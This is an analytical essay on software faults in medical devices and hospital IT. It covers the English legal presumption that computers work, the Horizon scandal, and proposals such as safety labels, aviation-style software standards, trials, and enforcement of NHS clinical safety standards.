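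As at Bridgend, computer evidence failed in court in the case of a nurse accused of stealing drugs from the Evelina London Children's Hospital. In *Tom Wainwright secures acquittal for nurse accused of stealing drugs*, Garden Court Chambers, the barristers' chambers that defended the nurse, writes that prosecution witnesses could not explain a series of errors in the reports from the hospital's computerised drug cabinets.

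### The presumption of reliability

In criminal cases, English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission recommended repealing this rule in 1997, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. A defendant who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden back to the prosecution.

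In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation, but it does so by avoiding technical questions. He also quotes the legal writer Stephen Mason, who finds it hypocritical that lawyers draft contracts warning that software contains errors while courts assume that it works. In *Computer says guilty*, Green (2023) notes that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice when rebutting it is unrealistic. The Bridgend defence discredited the data, but it needed two experts and a file that everyone had overlooked until the middle of the trial, and a nurse at a disciplinary hearing is unlikely to have either.

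The Post Office scandal made the rule notorious. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015. Harold and Prue Thimbleby drew a parallel with hospitals in *Patient Safety: stories for a digital world*, a 2024 booklet that also advises staff facing disciplinary proceedings. Swansea University presented it as a quick version of *Fix IT* for busy healthcare workers.

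Jo Hamilton, a former subpostmaster whose conviction the courts overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. That requirement might not have prevented her conviction, because Fujitsu staff gave evidence that Horizon was reliable and the Post Office failed to disclose bugs it knew about. The same witnesses could have satisfied the 1984 rule. Defendants needed the records of known faults at least as much as they needed courts to stop assuming that the computer was working.

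In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It worried that requiring proof that every device had worked could slow down cases, as the Law Society of Ireland reported in *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. It therefore proposed to cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device only records, such as a breathalyser reading. Its examples of software evidence include automated reports from handheld devices that hospital staff use to record their dealings with patients, which sounds very like Bridgend. But a glucose meter is also rather like a breathalyser, so the reform might cover the database searches but not the readings on the meters.

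The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". In a House of Lords debate in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), Lord Beamish referred to follow-up through the rules of criminal procedure, asked for the same in civil cases, and complained that the presumption itself would stay.

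Thomas and Thimbleby want to reverse the current legal presumption, so that if nobody can tell whether a computer contributed to an error, the law presumes that it did. They expect manufacturers to respond by fitting devices with event recorders, like an aircraft's black box, to be able to prove that their products had worked. The recorders would have to use open standards, because at present only the manufacturer can fully interpret the data, and it may be liable for what the data show.

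A recorder could have settled both cases above. Thimbleby suggests giving every blood test a serial number. If tests 1041 and 1043 reached the database, the hospital would know that 1042 was missing and could look for it. If a key bounced, a pump that logged the time of each key press would show two 6s too close together for a person to have pressed the key twice.

A reversed presumption would excuse some real negligence in criminal trials where a poor computer record is the only evidence. But prosecutors already have to make a jury sure of guilt, and such a record shouldn't be enough to do that. Presuming that a computer contributed also doesn't mean that nobody else did, so the three nurses who admitted faking results could still have gone to prison.

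The proposal is riskier in a claim for compensation, where the presumption could decide who pays. At Bridgend, it might have made the wrong party liable, because the hospital had not set up the system to require valid patient IDs and had not installed an Abbott patch for a fault that could garble readings. Thimbleby's case study proposes a more sensible, narrower version, in which a manufacturer that cannot produce a complete log is presumed liable for lost or corrupted data. Even then, the manufacturer would need a defence for cases where the hospital lost the log.

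### Contracts that keep faults quiet

Suppliers have less reason to look for bugs if somebody else pays for the consequences. A hold-harmless clause frees a supplier from liability for harm its product causes, and Thomas and Thimbleby want to ban such clauses. They cite Mersey Burns, an app for treating burns, whose licence denied liability and required users to cover any claims against the developers. Under a ban, the supplier would have to pay for the harm or insure against it, and would probably charge more. Large firms could bear the expense more easily than the developers of a small app.

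In the UK, a supplier cannot use a contract to escape liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, although it may be able to pass the cost on to a hospital. Thomas and Thimbleby say that since a 2008 Supreme Court case, US device makers have been immune from almost all claims over products the FDA has approved. That protection applies to devices that went through the FDA's strictest form of approval, but generally not to those cleared through 510(k), which include most infusion pumps.

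Confidentiality clauses prevent hospitals from learning about each other's problems. Thomas and Thimbleby say that cybersecurity researchers are already exempt from confidentiality law, and they propose the same exemption for safety research. A researcher could then name a dangerous record system and publish the evidence without fear of a lawsuit. The US has moved in this direction. Since 2020, federal rules have largely barred developers of certified record systems from restricting what customers say about safety problems, but the rules don't cover infusion pumps.

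### Reporting incidents and reviewing them

Thomas and Thimbleby expect many faults to go unreported even where no contract forbids reporting them, because few clinicians have the training to recognise a software problem and those who make a mistake have reasons to keep quiet. In the BCS article Thimbleby describes Kimberly Hiatt, an American nurse who reported her own calculation error. Her hospital put her on leave and investigated her, and she later killed herself. The reporting system can also be an obstacle. When Thomas and Thimbleby both tried the NHS incident-reporting website in January 2018, errors forced them to give up. The lack of reports is then taken as evidence that the equipment has no faults, as happened at Bridgend.

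Thimbleby proposes that BCS, or a body with similar expertise, set up a group to evaluate "any incident". Its members could read logs and source code, which a ward manager can't, and they wouldn't work for the manufacturer or the hospital. As in air accident investigations, the purpose would be to learn the right lessons, and he warns that blaming the programmer would be as unhelpful as blaming the nurse.

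He doesn't say who would pay. The NHS in England records more than two million safety incidents a year, so a group of experts couldn't examine them all and would need a way to pick out the likely computer faults. Thomas and Thimbleby put the cost of negligence claims at £1.6 billion in 2016–17, and guess that computers account for 1% of that, or £16 million. A team costing £2 million a year would then have to prevent an eighth of the computer-related claims by value to pay for itself, without counting the benefit to patients. Public money seems the best source, perhaps from a levy on manufacturers, provided they don't choose the reviewers. Funding is also a problem for the courts. Alistair Kelman and James Christie, who answered the ministry's call together, say in *Recommendations to Government* that their change to the law would be self-funded.

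The NHS in England has since rebuilt much of its system for handling incidents. By mid-2024 a new national reporting service had replaced the old one, and staff can use it to record that IT was involved. Since 2023, hospitals have followed a framework that separates learning from decisions about blame. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body became independent in the same year, and it can protect what staff tell its investigators. These changes bring hospitals closer to aviation's approach, but the body investigates only a few subjects a year. In 2025 the government accepted a proposal to move it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates and inspects hospitals. It would then lose the separation from the regulator that air accident investigators have. These changes do not apply in Wales, where Bridgend is.

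Central review can find a design problem when staff can see it. In NHS England's *Confusion between blood glucose and blood ketone test strips* (2026), the national safety team started from one incident in which somebody had used a ketone strip by mistake and read the result as blood sugar. The team searched other reports and found more mix-ups between strips that look alike. A nurse can see that two strips look alike, but after a key bounce she would see only a wrong number and a log recording that she had entered it, and would probably report a typing mistake.

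## His proposals for standards and testing, and whether the drug model fits software

If neither the nurse nor the pump's log will reveal a fault like key bounce, somebody has to find it before the pump reaches a ward. Thomas and Thimbleby end their lecture notes with 14 suggestions. About half concern how manufacturers develop software, who may write it and what hospitals can find out before they buy.

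Thimbleby and his co-authors would rather change the products than retrain the staff. Thimbleby, Lewis and Williams (2015), in *Making healthcare safer by understanding, designing and buying better IT*, give the example of cash machines that return the card before they hand over the money, so that customers don't leave the card behind, a change that required no customer training. Thomas and Thimbleby add that there are fewer developers to persuade than clinicians, managers and politicians.

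### Safety labels

Thomas and Thimbleby want every device and system to undergo safety tests and carry a rating, like the energy label on a fridge. Thimbleby and colleagues had proposed this in 2015, with EU tyre labels as the model. EU law requires companies to show a tyre's braking, noise and fuel efficiency grades at the point of sale, but doesn't tell them how to make a better tyre. Companies then compete on the grades. Fridges improved so much under a similar scheme that the EU added grades above A, although it also banned the least efficient models, so labels weren't the only pressure on fridge makers.

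Braking distance is easy to measure, but Thimbleby and colleagues concede that somebody would have to invent the measurements for medical devices. One obvious measure is the number of errors that users fail to notice. However, Thimbleby's two experiments on number entry ranked keypads and up/down buttons in opposite orders, so a label based on either might have misled buyers. It would be easier to start with faults that a tester can reproduce. For example, a tester with a checklist could find in a minute that one Baxter pump registered 100.5 as 1005 without any warning.

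Neither text names a body to do the testing. Thimbleby and colleagues suggest that the scheme could be voluntary, but the makers of the worst pumps would have no reason to join. Euro NCAP, the independent body that crash-tests cars in Europe, avoids this problem because it can buy a car and test it without the maker's agreement. In 1997 it gave the Rover 100, an ageing small car, one star out of four, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. A laboratory could buy pumps in the same way, as Thimbleby did. Record systems are harder to rate. The contrast between Pittsburgh and Seattle suggests that much depends on how each hospital sets them up, so a useful rating would have to cover the installed system.

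### Standards for the software and its programmers

The suggestion about DO-178C, the aviation software standard, is meant to catch faults before testing begins. For example, a pump maker would have to write down that the pump must reject a number with two decimal points, then trace that requirement to the code and to a test. An independent reviewer could see any gap, so the maker would have a reason to deal with bad input early, when doing so is cheap.

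Thomas and Thimbleby admit that DO-178C is "currently an insurmountably high hurdle for healthcare". They suggest a transition period or a derived standard, and point out that a volunteer organisation wrote DO-178C, so nobody has to wait for legislation. They also list IEC 62304, a process standard for medical software, among the alternatives. It classifies software by how badly a failure could hurt someone, but it doesn't require independent checks or tests that exercise all of the code. Adding those two requirements for the most dangerous devices seems a more realistic first step than adopting all of DO-178C.

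Even full compliance would only show that the software met its requirements, which may be wrong. The software in the two 737 MAX crashes largely did what Boeing had specified. Likewise, DO-178C contains nothing that would have led the maker of the pump at the Canadian cancer clinic to display how long the bag would last. Thomas and Thimbleby recognise that medicine is a poor source of requirements. Clinical papers on body mass index don't include the rule that a patient must weigh more than zero, so a programmer who follows them exactly may write an app that accepts a blank weight.

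Watching people use a product is a better way to find missing requirements. After the death at the clinic, investigators asked six nurses to program the same model of pump, and three of them entered something wrong. The pump displayed millilitres per hour as "ml", and one key was both the decimal point and an arrow. Six nurses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the experiment took only two hours and found faults that the maker could have fixed before selling the pump. Thimbleby and colleagues note that an international standard for medical devices already requires makers to run such experiments.

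Thomas and Thimbleby want this to continue after delivery, under another standard, ISO 9241, which treats design as a cycle of evaluation and improvement. The manufacturer would collect data and feedback from the wards and fix the problems it found. Hospitals would enforce this through their contracts, which now tend to reward delivery more than performance. For example, a hospital could hold back part of the price until the system had worked well for six months.

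They also want the engineers who write safety-critical clinical software, and the technicians who maintain it, to be at least as well qualified as clinicians are. They write that it takes about eight years to become an anaesthetist, but anyone can start programming an infusion pump this afternoon. Thimbleby told ICT&health that a student had programmed one of the apps in *Fix IT*. An engineer who could lose a licence would have a reason to refuse to release unsafe code. But aviation relies mainly on checking evidence about the software and doesn't license every programmer, and few programmers seek a licence they don't need. The US ran a professional engineering exam in software from 2013 to 2019, and only 81 people took it.

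### Phones and calculators

Clinicians also use ordinary calculators and phones, and Thomas and Thimbleby want regulators to cover these when people use them for care. Thimbleby and colleagues tried to work out the share of the world's population that lives in Wales:

3,063,500 ÷ 6,973,738,433 = 0.0004

For the same calculation, a Casio calculator gave 0.04, while an iPhone gave 0.004 when held upright and 0.0004, the right answer, when held sideways. The second number in the calculation has ten digits, and dropping the digits that don't fit on the screen would produce these wrong answers. Neither product reported an error.

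Medical apps can have similar problems. The burns app Mersey Burns warns that 4,880 kg is high for a newborn, but a user who thinks they typed 4.880 may not understand the warning, and it doesn't appear again if they repeat the entry.

A regulator could require the makers of a burns app to fix this. It would have less influence over Apple, which could state that its calculator is not for medical use. Hospitals choose what their staff work with, so it makes more sense to require them to supply a calculator that someone has checked.

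### What drug trials can and can't tell us about software

Thimbleby and colleagues call error "the unavoidable side effect of IT", and want regulators to manage it as they manage the side effects of drugs. The comparison is fair about who should have to provide the evidence, but software needs a different kind of evidence than drugs do.

Nobody can work out from a drug's formula everything it will do in the body, so the company has to try it on people. But a program can be read, and mathematical tools can check some of its properties for every possible input. Thomas and Thimbleby distrust testing because, although a single demonstration can prove that a pump ignores a decimal point, it is much harder to prove that a pump has no such faults. If a pump completes *n* realistic infusions without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that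 it fails less than once in a million infusions, the tester would need about three million infusions without a failure, and would have to start again whenever the maker changed the program.

Neither proof nor testing can show that patients do better with the software than without it. Drug trials are designed to show this for drugs, but Thomas and Thimbleby call randomised trials of hospital systems "effectively impossible". They are right that a hospital can't easily give a new record system to one patient and paper to the next, but it can choose at random which wards get the system first.

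Johanna Westbrook and colleagues did this at a children's hospital in Sydney and published the results in 2022. They randomised the order in which eight groups of wards received an electronic prescribing system. In the first 70 days the overall rate of prescribing errors hardly changed, but errors with the potential to harm a patient rose by 62%. A year after the system arrived, the overall error rate was 36% lower than before, though this comparison wasn't randomised because every ward had the system by then. The trial suggests one reason why before-and-after studies like the one in Pittsburgh, which covered only five months, can look so alarming.

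Trials can also find harm in software that works as its designers intended. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,981 clinicians. When clinicians in one group ordered two drugs that interact dangerously, the software imposed a near-total block, while the other group got the usual procedure. The block changed far more orders than the usual procedure did, but it also delayed treatment that four patients needed, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

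Thomas and Thimbleby rely on evidence of this sort themselves. They write that the government predicted savings of £1.2 billion from telehealth, in which patients send readings from home, but that later studies found no real benefits and higher costs. The main English study randomised 179 general practices with 3,230 patients. It found telehealth too expensive for the benefit it brought, but 4.6% of the telehealth patients died within a year, compared with 8.3% of the others. The researchers were cautious about that difference, but it makes "no real benefits" too strong a claim.

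Trials are therefore not "effectively impossible" in general, though trials that measure rare deaths nearly are. If a new system cut a hospital death rate from 3% to 2.7%, a trial would need about 48,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A trial that randomises by ward needs more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With *m* patients per ward, and a share *ρ* of the variation lying between wards, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 100 patients per ward and a *ρ* of 0.02, that factor is about three, so each group would need about 144,000 patients. The Sydney trial and its follow-up covered 4,821 patients.

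Clinical trials suit systems that change how a whole ward works, and they can measure common errors. They won't find a key that bounces once in 100,000 presses, so regulators also need evidence about the program itself. Regulating software "as strictly as drugs" can't sensibly mean three phases of trials for every version, but it can mean that the maker has to convince an independent body before selling the product for a stated use, and that this body can withdraw the product later.

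### Updates, delay and innovation

Applying drug rules literally can make a product less safe. Thomas and Thimbleby describe an oxygen cylinder with a computer that controls the flow. The oxygen counts as a medicine and the computer as a device, and they say that UK medicine rules forbid putting the device's instructions or warnings on the cylinder, although the computer and cylinder are inseparable.

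Updates are a more common difficulty. In May 2005 the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow upgraded its radiotherapy software, but staff kept using the old calculation forms. A feature of the new version changed the meaning of a figure they copied onto these forms. As a result, a patient, Lisa Norris, received too high a dose in 19 treatments. She died in 2006. Approving the original version would not have prevented this. But demanding a full review of every change would leave known faults in use for longer, and Thomas and Thimbleby already worry that makers avoid fixing faults in case a fix looks like an admission of liability. Even a good fix causes problems, because for a while a hospital will have pumps that look the same but behave differently. The review needs to match the size of the change and cover the forms and habits staff developed around the old version.

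Strict approval would also delay useful software. If the Sydney results are typical, a hospital that waits five years for a prescribing system will make many errors that the system would have prevented. This objection is strong against Thimbleby's suggestion of holding back a new blockchain until 2033, but weaker against introducing a system ward by ward, because patients start to benefit while evidence is still being collected.

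Vendors say that regulation inhibits innovation, which Thomas and Thimbleby find ironic when there is so little of it. They reply that aviation shows tighter standards to be "no obstacle to manufacturers". That is true of Boeing and Airbus, which can spread the cost over decades of sales, but a three-person company with an app can't do the same. A better reply is that DO-178C, aviation's software standard, requires less of less dangerous software and nothing of software whose failure wouldn't affect safety. Under such a system, a small company could face few requirements for appointment reminders but would face strict ones for a dose calculator.

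### Standards that hospitals don't follow

The NHS in England already has compulsory safety standards for health IT, and their record suggests that writing a better standard is not enough. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify how its product could harm patients, reduce the risks and set out the evidence in a safety case. DCB0160 requires each hospital to do the same for its own use of the product, including updates. NHS England describes this work as "legally required" in its guidance. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessments.

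No central body checks that they do. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 178 reported 14,747 tools in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations gave enough detail, 17.3% of the tools had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance. Most were regional planning boards, which typically have only a handful of tools, but one was a trust with 50, so full compliance is possible on a larger scale.

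The survey couldn't show whether tools with missing documents were actually dangerous, or whether tools with safety cases copied from a template were actually safe. Organisations also disagreed about what to count, and one thought the standards covered only its five core record systems. Oskrochi has a professional interest in the subject, since he is head of safety at Curistica, a digital health consultancy, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. But the figures came from the organisations, which had little reason to make themselves look worse.

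A council of clinical safety officers has argued that old systems which have run for years without trouble are probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. The mix-up of patient data passed to QRISK lasted from 2009 to 2016, and a fault in the national breast screening system, which affected 122,000 women, went undetected for nine years. These selected examples can't show how many old systems have hidden faults, but they do show that years without known trouble are weak evidence of safety.

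The same researchers examined the causes in a follow-up in *BMJ Innovations*, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026 in *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. Hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, probably an overestimate because most officers had other duties. The average trust in the 2025 survey had 107 tools, or about 80 for each full-time officer, which leaves less than three working days a year for each tool. Officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, compared with the eight years Thomas and Thimbleby cite for anaesthetists.

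The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to enforce the standards. Enforcement seems more urgent than adopting DO-178C, which would probably be ignored too if nobody checked compliance. A company can't sell a new medicine without a licence, but hospitals have been using thousands of tools without the documents the law requires, and nobody has stopped them.

In England, after the regulator licenses a drug, a second body, NICE, assesses whether it works well enough to justify its price. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International and two partners called for similar assessments of software. Privacy International's *Is Your Doctor an App Now?* reviews how India, Indonesia, Thailand and the UK assess the digital tools in their public health systems. The groups found that procedures exist for some tools but need improving, and they want assessments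 to cover safety, clinical effectiveness and value for money. Their study is a policy review and doesn't measure how many patients are harmed by weak assessment. One practical advantage of the proposal is that a public health system can refuse to buy a tool without waiting for device law to change.

### Thimbleby on AI

AI makes these gaps in compliance more pressing. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, write that many clinicians didn't know they had legal duties when using digital tools. This became clear when NHS England sent a letter about AI products that listen to consultations.

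Thimbleby's own remarks on medical AI are more general. In 2018 he and Thomas mentioned in passing that AI could help to catch human error. In 2022 he told ICT&health that AI can work but "isn't a panacea". His example concerned the handling of patient data rather than wrong answers from AI. A hospital had given patient data to an AI company, and when the company was sold, the data went to a new owner that had never signed the original agreement.

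In *Improving Science That Uses Code*, Thimbleby (2023) criticises unreliable code in research, including AI. He proposes that professional software engineers help scientists with their programs, and that boards review the code as ethics committees review experiments. His subject is research rather than the AI that hospitals use on patients, but two of the three journals he surveyed publish studies of digital health. None of the 32 papers he sampled gave evidence that anyone had properly tested the code. Eight offered their code on request, but nearly three years after asking for it, he had received none.
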